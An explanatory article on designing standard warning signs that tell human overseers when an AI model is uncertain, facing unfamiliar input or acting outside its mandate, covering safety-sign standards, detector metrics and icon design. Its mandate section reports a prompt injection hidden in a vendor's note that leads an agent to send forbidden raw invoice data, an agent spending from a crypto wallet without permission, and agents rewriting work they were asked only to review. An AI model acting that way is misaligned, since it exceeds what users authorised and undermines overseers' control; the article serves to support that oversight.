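# Standard visual warning signs for AI: showing human overseers when a model is uncertain, on unfamiliar input or outside its mandate

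## What a warning sign does, and what an AI warning sign would have to say

A visual warning sign for AI is a mark on a screen that alerts an overseer to a problem, or a likely problem, with what an AI system has produced or is about to do. The overseer is the person who monitors the system's outputs or actions and can check, correct or stop them. Suppose an overseer at an insurance company is reviewing claim assessments drafted by a language model, and a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark appears beside one of them. She can approve the assessment, redo it by hand, ask a colleague, or cut the system off from the company's mail and payment accounts. She can't tell from the triangle alone which to do. If the model was unsure of its figure, she should recheck the figure. If the claim concerns a kind of accident absent from the model's training data, she should set the assessment aside,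 however confident it looks. If the model was only supposed to assess the claim but has already written to the claimant, she should stop the system, even though the figure may be right.

Can overseers reliably tell from a standard set of icons and signal conventions whether a model is uncertain, on unfamiliar input or outside its mandate, and will they then respond sensibly? Hazard labels and road signs give some reason for hope, since people do learn to read a small code of shapes and colours. They are an imperfect precedent, though, because a road sign marks a permanent feature such as a bend, while an AI warning sign would have to track conditions that come and go.

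### How a safety sign is built

The yellow warning triangle is part of ISO 3864, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for safety signs in workplaces and public areas. The part on design principles, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2011), defines a safety sign as a colour and geometric shape that together give a general message, with a graphical symbol inside that makes the message specific. A yellow triangle with a black border warns of a hazard, so someone who has never seen the symbol for a hot surface can still tell that some hazard is near. A red ring with a diagonal bar forbids something, and a blue disc requires an action, such as wearing gloves. Green squares mark escape routes and first aid, and red squares mark fire equipment. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Graphical symbols*, yellow must cover at least half of a warning sign.

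The general warning sign is the triangle with an exclamation mark inside, and it does not indicate a specific hazard. ISO specifies in its public booklet on the symbols that text or additional signs will accompany it to explain the reason for the warning. The bare triangle beside the fourteenth claim is therefore incomplete under ISO's rules.

The American code, ANSI Z535, relies more on words. A signal word is a word that states how severe a hazard is, and ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, gives each one a definition and a colour in the part of the code that covers product labels:

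| Signal word | Colours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | white on red | a hazardous situation that will cause death or serious injury unless people avoid it |
| WARNING | black on orange | a hazardous situation that could cause death or serious injury |
| CAUTION | black on yellow | a hazardous situation that could cause minor or moderate injury |
| NOTICE | white italics on blue | practices unrelated to physical injury |
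| SAFETY INSTRUCTIONS | white on green | specific safety instructions or procedures |

The definitions of DANGER and WARNING differ by one verb, "will" for DANGER and "could" for WARNING. A manufacturer picks the word after a risk assessment that considers how severe and how likely the injury is. ISO's standard for product labels uses the three injury words (DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION) the same way as the American code, according to *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*, a 2014 column in In Compliance Magazine by Geoffrey Peckham, who then chaired the committee behind the American code.

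None of these conventions fits AI neatly. The signal words are defined by bodily injury, so a badly wrong claim assessment would rate no more than a NOTICE. Yellow is also ambiguous, because on a triangle it covers hazards of any severity, including electrocution, while behind a signal word it marks the mildest level of injury. Readers don't reliably follow the definitions either. WARNING is meant to signal a possible death and CAUTION a lesser injury, but *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a review of two decades of experiments, found that people distinguished the two much less clearly than they did DANGER, which they consistently ranked highest, and NOTICE, which they ranked lowest.

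ISO standardises safety signs because goods and workers cross borders, people need safety information that depends as little as possible on words, and differing local designs can lead to confusion and accidents. ANSI likewise wants to stop designs from multiplying. The same reasoning applies to an overseer who works with AI systems from several vendors and would otherwise have to learn a different set of signs for each. ISO adds that standardised signs do not replace proper working methods, instructions and training.

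In 2024, ANSI published a new part of the American series that extends the same colours, words and symbols to websites, apps and displays built into products. It also allows for safety information that updates itself or depends on the situation. A later section covers whether any official standard addresses the AI conditions themselves.

### From the triangle to the decision

The usual account of how a well-drawn warning sign can still fail is the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed from research on product and workplace warnings. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list the stages within the receiver as attention switching to the warning, attention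 staying on it, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and possibly behaviour. A block at any stage defeats the warning, even if the other stages go well.

The overseer in the insurance office has to get through four stages before she acts on a warning. She has to look up from the figures for long enough to take in what is beside the triangle. She has to understand that it is about this assessment, and not, for example, a sign that the claimant is suspected of fraud. She has to believe it, which she may not do if she found nothing wrong the last ten times a triangle appeared. Finally, she has to make time to act on it, even with forty more claims to clear before five o'clock. If nine in ten overseers who reach each stage get past it (an invented figure), about two in three act on the warning.

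C-HIP is a scheme for sorting findings and doesn't itself give a compliance rate. It is useful here for separating different kinds of success, such as noticing a warning and believing it. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning placed on the file cabinet they were handling. That is an excellent result for noticing, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed the warning. Mayhorn and Wogalter add that the surroundings also matter, including the lighting and the other people in the room. For an overseer, the surroundings include the length of the queue and every other alert on the screen.

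Wogalter and colleagues divide an effective warning into four parts: a signal word to attract attention, an identification of the hazard, an explanation of the consequences, and directions for avoiding them. They allow a designer to omit a part only where the rest makes it obvious. A triangle alone attracts attention but leaves the overseer to guess the hazard, its consequences and how to avoid them. A usable version might carry the words "Unfamiliar type of claim. Estimate may be far off. Assess by hand."

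Warnings are only one way to deal with a hazard. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) treat them as one of several methods of controlling hazards in the workplace, and Peckham advises manufacturers to eliminate a risk, guard against it or communicate it. Where software can block a forbidden action, blocking it is a stronger remedy than putting a warning sign beside it.

### Three conditions, three different problems

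A symbol's referent is the thing or condition it is meant to represent. Flames and slippery floors are easy referents because people can picture them. Wogalter and colleagues report that pictorial symbols work best for simple, concrete concepts and less well for abstract ones. All three conditions an AI sign would have to convey are abstract.

An answer is uncertain when the model estimates that it has a low chance of being right. For example, two drivers might give opposite accounts of a collision. The model has seen thousands of similar claims and nothing about this one is unusual, but it estimates a 55% chance that the first driver was at fault. More familiarity with such claims would not help much, because the evidence in this one is thin.

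An out-of-distribution input is an input of a kind that the model's training data did not cover. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, illustrate the trouble with a toy classifier that sorts pictures into vehicles and animals. Its training pictures show aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. Shown a ship, it answers "vehicle", which is right. Shown a deer, it also answers "vehicle", and it is equally confident both times. (Su and colleagues would keep the term "out-of-distribution" for pictures that are neither vehicle nor animal. On the broader definition used here, the deer qualifies.)

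So a model can be confident and out of distribution at once, and the experiments behind the toy example suggest that this is common. Su and colleagues trained five types of image classifier to recognise broad categories, then tested them on subtypes held out of training. Accuracy on these unseen subtypes was between 30% and 70%, while average confidence stayed between 64% and 90%. On the largest dataset, one standard network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, but its confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Confidence fell by an average of 10 points on the unseen subtypes, compared with 17 points on familiar images that had been degraded enough to cause the same drop in accuracy. Most of the networks were fairly small and trained from scratch. Pretraining reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

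Confidence can also fail as a warning when images are visibly bad. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial scenes under simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers still let nearly all of them through. A warning triangle triggered by low confidence would have stayed off for many wrong answers.

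The remaining condition is that the system is acting outside its mandate. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending mail or editing files, and its mandate is the set of tasks, resources and effects that a person has authorised. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices against the books and tells it that the outside auditor may receive only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use the mail tool, and the file name is unremarkable. Every row in the file may also be correct. Sending it is still forbidden, because the rows came from the raw invoices and the user said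 at the start that the auditor may receive only totals.

A model can act outside its mandate even when its output is accurate and its actions are harmless. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports a case from June 2026 in which an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and used a wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing it. The tokens had little real-world value, but nobody had authorised the model to collect or spend them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that a safety test which looks only at harmful consequences would score such behaviour as safe. In its test of 24 combinations of model and agent software, agents exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of cases under ordinary, benign pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injected instructions, so this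 can happen without an attacker.

Users describe milder versions. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of delegation failures, one user wanted an agent to advise on a document and found it rewriting sections instead. Even if the rewriting was good, it was outside the mandate because the user wanted advice. But users are not always certain what they want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reviewed what an agent had done for them, and their possible answers included "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" and "Not sure".

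### Live signals, standing labels and the detector behind the sign

Most ISO 3864 signs are fixed in place. The hazard marked by an electricity sign on a transformer is constant, so no instrument has to decide when to show the sign. Some AI warnings work the same way. A standing label applies to a whole system or project and states its general risks. Data Hazards, a community project described in The Turing Way, offers 11 such labels, modelled on chemical hazard symbols. Each has an image, a title, a description, examples and suggested precautions; one marks a high environmental impact. People apply them to an entire data science project, often before anyone uses its results.

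A live signal appears when a system detects some condition in a particular output or action. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, show one from a system that recommends treatment for head and neck cancer. A yellow thumb, pointing up or down, indicates how much data the model had behind that recommendation. The designers also considered plain text warnings, which Marai and colleagues compare to the ineffective disclaimers on AI-written search summaries, and bolder markers, which hid the prediction. The article is a research agenda and does not test whether clinicians make better decisions with the icon.

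The insurance overseer needs a live signal. She already knows that language models make mistakes, and a permanent reminder would not help her choose between the fourteenth claim and the fifteenth. Marai and colleagues mention a similar view from a German court, which in 2026 held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users knew not to trust such information blindly.

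A live signal needs a detector, though, so it can be wrong in ways that a printed sign cannot. It can light up when there is no problem or stay dark when there is one, and in the second case the overseer may assume that nothing is wrong.

The hit rate is the share of real problems that a detector flags. Hossain and colleagues' monitor for forbidden agent actions detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would never have seen the other 13. A detector that flagged every action would score 100%, so the hit rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, the share of problem-free cases that the detector flags.

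Someone looking at a lit triangle needs to know how likely the problem is to be real, and neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate measures that. The measure they need is the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real problems. It depends on both the detector and how common the problem is. Hossain and colleagues paired every attack scenario in their benchmark with a harmless one. In an office where agents rarely exceed their mandate, a much larger share of the same detector's flags would be false, even with the same hit rate and false alarm rate.

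Uncertainty signs are usually based on the model's stated confidence, so they also depend on calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration is a property of averages, and Lehmann and colleagues point out that even an uninformative model can be well calibrated. If 70% of claims deserve payment, a model that gives every claim a 70% chance of deserving it is perfectly calibrated, but a warning triangle based on its confidence would appear beside every claim or none.

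## Deciding which conditions can be detected well enough to deserve a sign

A warning sign can be no more accurate than the detector that switches it on. For uncertainty and unfamiliar input, the detector is usually a score that software computes for each output, plus a threshold above which the sign lights up. AUROC measures how well the score separates bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. A tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence is off by about 15 percentage points on average.

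A triangle that marks the least confident outputs needs a good AUROC. A label such as "70% sure" also needs a low ECE, meaning that stated confidence is close to actual accuracy. A detector can have one without the other. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a Microsoft model separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.811) but was badly overconfident (ECE 0.331).

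Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the same split in mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that turned out to be valid and still open, its average stated chance was 62%, and it resolved nine, or 10%. The ECE was 0.513. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with the highest stated chances included four of the nine successes. A mathematician could reasonably use the numbers to decide which conjecture to try first, though not to decide whether an attempt is likely to succeed. (With only nine successes, the AUROC is itself a rough figure.)

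### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The score that takes the least computation is based on token probabilities. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Suppose a model assessing a claim blames the "second driver", and it gave "second" a probability of 0.6 and "driver" 0.99. Multiplying these gives the phrase a score of 0.59. But the score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as meaning, so it may be low only because the model could have put the same finding in several ways. Many vendors also don't disclose these probabilities.

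Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids both problems. Software asks the model the same question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If the second driver is at fault in seven of ten drafts, the confidence is 0.7. A related score, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on one set of factual questions in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for a score based on token probabilities. However, generating ten drafts takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method suits short answers best, because two correct computer programs may share almost no lines.

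A model can also make the same mistake every time. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer made up about 84% of its samples on average but was right only 48% of the time. A sign triggered by disagreement between sampled answers would have missed many of those errors.

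The remaining method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes almost no extra computation and works for any kind of output, including a long series of actions by an agent. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with agreement among ten sampled answers on tests of reasoning, coding and image questions, and tried it on three sets of agent tasks. The ranges below run from each model's worst test to its best.

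| Model | Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | stated confidence, nine tests | 0.670–0.943 | 0.025–0.164 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | agreement of ten samples, six tests | 0.598–0.865 | 0.090–0.256 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | stated confidence, nine tests | 0.587–0.922 | 0.076–0.222 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | agreement of ten samples, six tests | 0.663–0.909 | 0.053–0.335 |

How well failures can be detected depends more on the task than on the model or the method. Claude's stated confidence was a good detector of failure in simulated science experiments (0.943) but a mediocre one on hard reasoning puzzles (0.670). Token probabilities vary at least as much. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.90 on one dataset and 0.49 to 0.62 on another, where they were sometimes no better than chance. If a vendor quotes a single AUROC for a model, a buyer therefore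 still knows little about how well an uncertainty sign would work on, for example, insurance claims.

Vendors rarely publish calibration figures. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration figures in any it checked after GPT-4's. Newer models aren't always better calibrated, either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a mean squared gap between confidence and outcome of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every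 time.

Some models' stated confidence varies too little to trigger an uncertainty sign. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 questions about financial documents to GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each. When given a folder containing only the relevant documents, the model stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, but 17% of them were wrong. A warning triangle set to light up below 90% would never have appeared. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better, with 95% of the answers it gave at that confidence level correct. The study is small, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

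Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their method stores the model's past answers and the grades they later received. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and checks how often the model was right. It then shows the model that record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two numbers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the worst AUROC on the nine tests from 0.670 to 0.767 and kept every ECE below 0.10. Averaged over four reasoning tests and four models, the least confident fifth of answers contained half of the errors.

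The insurance office could build such a record from its adjusters' corrections, but the grades have to come from outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues let the model grade itself, the record became worse than one with no grades, because the model approved the confident mistakes that the record was meant to catch.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Unfamiliar input needs its own detector because confidence can stay high on it, as it did for Su and colleagues' image classifiers. One approach measures distance from the training data. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer, and inputs that it treats alike get similar lists. Software saves the lists for the training examples, then computes the list for each new input and measures its distance from the nearest saved lists or from the centre of them all. The centre measurement also accounts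 for the saved lists spreading further in some directions than in others. A designer then picks a threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of familiar examples exceed.

That choice fixes the false alarm rate on familiar input at 5%, but the hit rate can only be measured by testing the detector on unfamiliar inputs, and it depends heavily on which ones the tester collects. A detector for car insurance claims would probably spot a cake recipe every time and miss many claims about electric scooters, so an AUROC for unfamiliar input means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

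The 5% can drift as well. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, similarly set thresholds on a score for how unusual a proposed answer is. They prove that the error rates hold for new cases if those cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. They call this assumption fragile, partly because people change how they work once they have an AI system. Their alternative adjusts the threshold after every case, which requires someone to supply the right answer each time.

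A more basic obstacle with commercial language models is that the office doesn't have the training data, so it can't measure how far a new claim is from it. The office can measure how far the claim is from those its own adjusters have already checked. A sign based on that distance would mean "unlike the claims we have checked", which is narrower than "unlike the training data" but arguably more useful to the overseer, because she then knows that the office has no track record to rely on.

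The other approach is to measure disagreement between models. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks learn much the same thing where the data are plentiful, but elsewhere their answers tend to spread out because the data don't force them to agree. Five networks might estimate the cost of an ordinary bumper repair at between $900 and $1,000, and the repair of a vintage fire engine at anywhere from $2,000 to $30,000.

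Disagreement between networks can indicate uncertainty, but agreement doesn't rule it out, because networks with similar training can be wrong together. Choosing models from different vendors helps less than one might hope. Sánchez compared models from six laboratories on the same document questions and found that they tended to fail on the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under corrected grading.

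Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) combine these methods in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which deals with leaks during the refuelling of ships. A group of networks estimates the size of the leak. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds that typically widen as inputs differ more from its training data. An input guard rejects sensor readings with the wrong format or an impossible value, and a monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs. The forecasts were well calibrated on test data, but the same experiment, which released hydrogen in an open-ended rectangular channel, supplied both the training and test data. No public data exist for the room on a ship where the system would work, so every input would be unfamiliar to some degree when the system was first used at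 sea. Flehmig and colleagues keep the emergency shutdown entirely separate from the AI, so it trips at a dangerous gas concentration whatever the forecast shows.

### What people did with a model's own doubts

An AUROC of 0.6 is better than guessing, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a weak warning is better than none. In its puzzle task, a human Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and an AI Worker sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper describes a piece, such as the pink one with a spiral, and the Worker places one on a board that the Helper can't see. If two pieces match the description, the Worker may place the wrong one and report that the job is done.

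To find a usable detector, Poelitz and colleagues first scored 554 placements by GPT-4.1, 53% of them correct, in several ways. The raw token probability of the chosen piece averaged 0.97, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.64. Rescaling the probabilities to fit the model's actual accuracy cut the ECE to 0.16, but the AUROC was 0.62. Asking the model separately for a probability for each of the 24 pieces gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65. Both methods greatly improved calibration but did little to help the scores distinguish right placements from wrong ones.

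The way the model handled look-alikes partly explains this. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the model correctly spread its probability over more pieces. But when they added similar pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the spread barely changed. The model often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece and was about as confident in it as it had been in the right one.

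The researchers then tested whether this spread, measured as entropy, could trigger a hedge (a phrase that expresses doubt). Its AUROC for detecting the model's own wrong placements was between 0.55 and 0.66 across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rule that hedged whenever entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but would also have hedged 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

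Poelitz and colleagues recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom to see how people would respond to such hedges. Each participant read recorded exchanges from the Helper's side and decided whether to accept a placement, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
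|---|---|---|
| the Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| the message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| the description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% |
| the description plus hedges triggered by the model's entropy | 60% | 50% |
| the original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell correct placements from wrong ones at all. When the researchers used the answer key to aim hedges perfectly, the hedges helped participants about as much as seeing the board did, even though they covered only about half of the wrong placements. No real system could produce these hedges, because it would not have the answer key.

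The hedges triggered by entropy are the realistic case. They fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, so 69% of them were justified, only slightly above the 64% of all placements in this part of the study that were wrong. Participants still took the hedges seriously. When a hedge fell on a correct placement, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% among people who saw the same placement described without a hedge.

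These hedges did clearly worse than the perfectly aimed ones. They may also have done worse than a description with no hedge, but that difference was not statistically significant, and participants were only stating what they would do in someone else's recorded conversation. The description alone needed no detector, and it reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without reducing acceptance of correct ones. A designer with a weak detector might do better to show the overseer more of what the model did.

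### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Roughly half of the placements in the puzzle were wrong, but many systems make far fewer errors. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Suppose the insurance model produces 1,000 assessments, of which 20 are wrong, and the office sets its detector to a false alarm rate of 10%. The detector will raise false alarms on 98 of the 980 correct assessments, however many of the 20 errors it catches.

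The number of errors caught does depend on the detector, and a standard simplification links it to the AUROC. Assume that the scores of correct outputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the scores of wrong outputs follow a curve of the same width, shifted upwards by *d* standard deviations. The AUROC is the chance that a random score from the upper curve beats a random score from the lower one. The difference between two such scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so

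AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.90 gives *d* = 1.81. A threshold that only 10% of correct outputs exceed lies 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. The share of wrong outputs above it, which is the hit rate, is Φ(1.81 − 1.28) = Φ(0.53), or about 70%.

| AUROC | *d* | Hit rate | Errors flagged | False alarms | Predictive value | Errors among unflagged outputs |
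|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 18% | 4 of 20 | 98 | about 4% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 70% | 14 of 20 | 98 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 17 of 20 | 98 | about 15% | 0.3% |

The share of a detector's flags that are real depends on how common errors are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 assessments are wrong, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 14 errors and 98 correct outputs, or seven false flags for every real one. Even if it caught all 20 errors, only 17% of its flags (20 of 118) would be real, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If 200 of the 1,000 assessments were wrong, the same detector would flag 140 errors and 80 correct outputs, and 64% of its flags would be real.

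The office could raise the threshold. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would flag about 10 errors and 10 correct outputs. Half of its flags would be real, but half of the errors would carry no flag. (A later section covers what frequent false alarms do to an overseer's attention.)

Real detectors show how much the threshold matters. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as checkers of other models' answers. When the task was to find statements that conflicted with a source document or had no support in it, GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper Perplexity Decider both had a balanced accuracy of about 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers passed. GPT-6 Sol caught 94% of the bad answers but wrongly flagged 29% of the good ones, while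 Perplexity Decider caught 69% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones.

In Liu and colleagues' test, about a third of the answers were bad. If only 20 in 1,000 were bad and both models kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, GPT-6 Sol would raise about 301 flags per 1,000 answers, of which 19 would be correct (6%), while Perplexity Decider would raise about 45, of which 14 would be correct (30%). An overseer would have good reason to treat the two signs differently, even though the detectors have about the same balanced accuracy.

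### What an unlit sign means

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the device that worked the valve had electric power. The control system had cut that power to close the valve, but the valve stayed open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. Equipment failures, training and other confusing instruments also contributed, but the operators might have closed a backup valve much sooner if the light had shown the valve's position.

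A sign for AI output has the same weakness, because it shows what a detector found, which may differ from the condition the overseer cares about. An uncertainty triangle based on repeated sampling lights up when the sampled answers disagree. A dark triangle means only that the sampled answers agreed, and Claude Opus 4.6's answers on SimpleQA show how far agreement can be from correctness.

A dark triangle can also mean that no check took place. The vendor may not supply token probabilities, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in Poelitz and colleagues' experiment. A long agent task may be too expensive to repeat ten times. Or the model may not state a confidence, as happened with 14 wrong answers in Sánchez's study.

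A detector can therefore return a flag, no flag, or no result. If the sign can only be lit or dark, the designer has to treat a missing result as either a flag or no flag. Researchers who needed a number for every answer made this choice in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues counted a missing confidence as 100%, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as 25%, the level of a random guess among four options. Either convention may do for a benchmark. On a warning sign, the 100% convention would turn the triangle off whenever the check failed, leaving the overseer in the position of the operators at Three Mile Island. With the 25% convention, a check that failed at random on 50 of the 1,000 assessments would light 50 triangles, and only about one of them would mark an error.

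Neither is acceptable, so the sign needs a separate state for "check not run". This state also calls for a different response from the overseer, who can run the check again or treat the assessment as she would have before the office had a detector.

### When a condition should get no sign

Suppose checking an assessment takes five minutes and fixing a missed error takes 100 minutes. If a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5 / 100, or 5%. If checks sometimes miss errors, the chance has to be higher. A sign is useful only if the error rate is above 5% when the sign is lit and below 5% when it isn't.

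In the 1,000-output example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 passes because 12.5% of lit outputs and 0.7% of dark ones are wrong. The detector with an AUROC of 0.60 fails because its figures are about 4% and 1.8%, so a sensible overseer would leave the assessment unchecked whether or not the triangle was lit. If errors were so harmful that the threshold for checking was 1%, she should check every assessment, and the sign would still make no difference. The puzzle shows that a weak detector is rarely useful even when errors are common. If GPT-4.1's placements had been hedged whenever its entropy was above the median, about 53% of the hedged placements and 41% of the others would have been wrong, and few tasks have a threshold for checking between those figures.

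The office has to measure these rates on its own outputs, including the kinds of unfamiliar claim it expects. A thousand assessments may not be enough. If they contain only 20 errors and a detector flags 14 of them, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so testers will usually need to collect extra errors. The same test applies to monitors for agents' actions, which a later section covers.

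A condition should get no sign if there are too few checked examples to measure the detector, or if the measured error rates for outputs with the sign lit and outputs with it dark are both above or both below the error rate at which checking is worthwhile. General risks can go on a standing label instead. Where even one missed case would be intolerable, the system needs a block or an independent safeguard like the hydrogen shutdown, whether or not it also has a sign.

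## Choosing shape, colour, words and number of levels

Once an office has a detector worth acting on, it needs to design the sign. A designer can show a hot surface with wavy lines and a hand, but a model's uncertainty has no visible form to draw. Carmakers have faced a similar problem because dashboards must show whether the car or the driver is in control.

### Icon alone, or icon with words

Richardson, Revell and colleagues (2021), in *The iconography of vehicle automation*, showed seven people the vehicle automation icons used by four carmakers and two driving simulators. Most of the icons were variations on a steering wheel. Most participants recognised the icons for automation being switched on, but some took the icons for pictures of the road ahead ("road narrows, slow down"). One icon would have led one participant to put their hands on the wheel and another to take them off. Taking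 them off by mistake in a real car could leave nobody steering.

Richardson and colleagues explain these readings with an older division of icons into three types. A pictorial icon shows the thing itself. A concept-related icon, such as the steering wheel, shows something associated with it. An arbitrary icon has meaning only by convention, and people find this type the hardest to learn. The participants who had used driver-assistance systems least were the most likely to misread the icons.

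A sign for uncertainty can't be pictorial. A fork in the road would be concept-related, but an overseer who saw it beside a motor insurance claim might think it showed the junction where the cars collided. A question mark is arbitrary, although people already know it from writing, but they also know it as the button that opens a help page.

Participants in the focus group understood icons with a text label more easily than icons without one, though some found the text annoying or too long. One two-hour session with seven people can't show how large the benefit is, but the result agrees with the advice from warning research that a sign should state the hazard and how to avoid it. Richardson and colleagues cite studies in which people recognised well-designed icons faster and more accurately than text, and icons also take up less of a crowded screen. For an abstract condition, then, the words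 should convey the meaning, and the icon should help an overseer who already knows it to find the three marked claims in a list of forty.

Data Hazards' *Data Hazard labels*, a set of labels for data science projects, also pairs each image with words. The words help because few people would guess "Difficult To Understand" or "Automates Decision Making" from a picture.

These labels have been tested as aids to discussion rather than as signs to be read quickly. *Using Data Hazards to support safe and ethical digital footprint research* (Di Cara, Zelenka and colleagues, 2023) describes three events at which 15 researchers, from PhD students to professors, discussed a project to predict mental health from Twitter posts. The discussions and a survey identified four labels as the most relevant: lack of community involvement, reinforcing existing bias, privacy, and danger of misuse. So the labels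 can help researchers discuss a project's risks at length. But the paper reports no test of whether a newcomer can tell what an image means, and an overseer with a queue of claims has only a few seconds to read a sign.

### Shape

Each shape in ISO's safety signs has a general meaning, and a designer of AI signs can borrow some of these meanings. The yellow triangle suits uncertain answers and unfamiliar inputs, because in either case something may be wrong and the overseer should take care.

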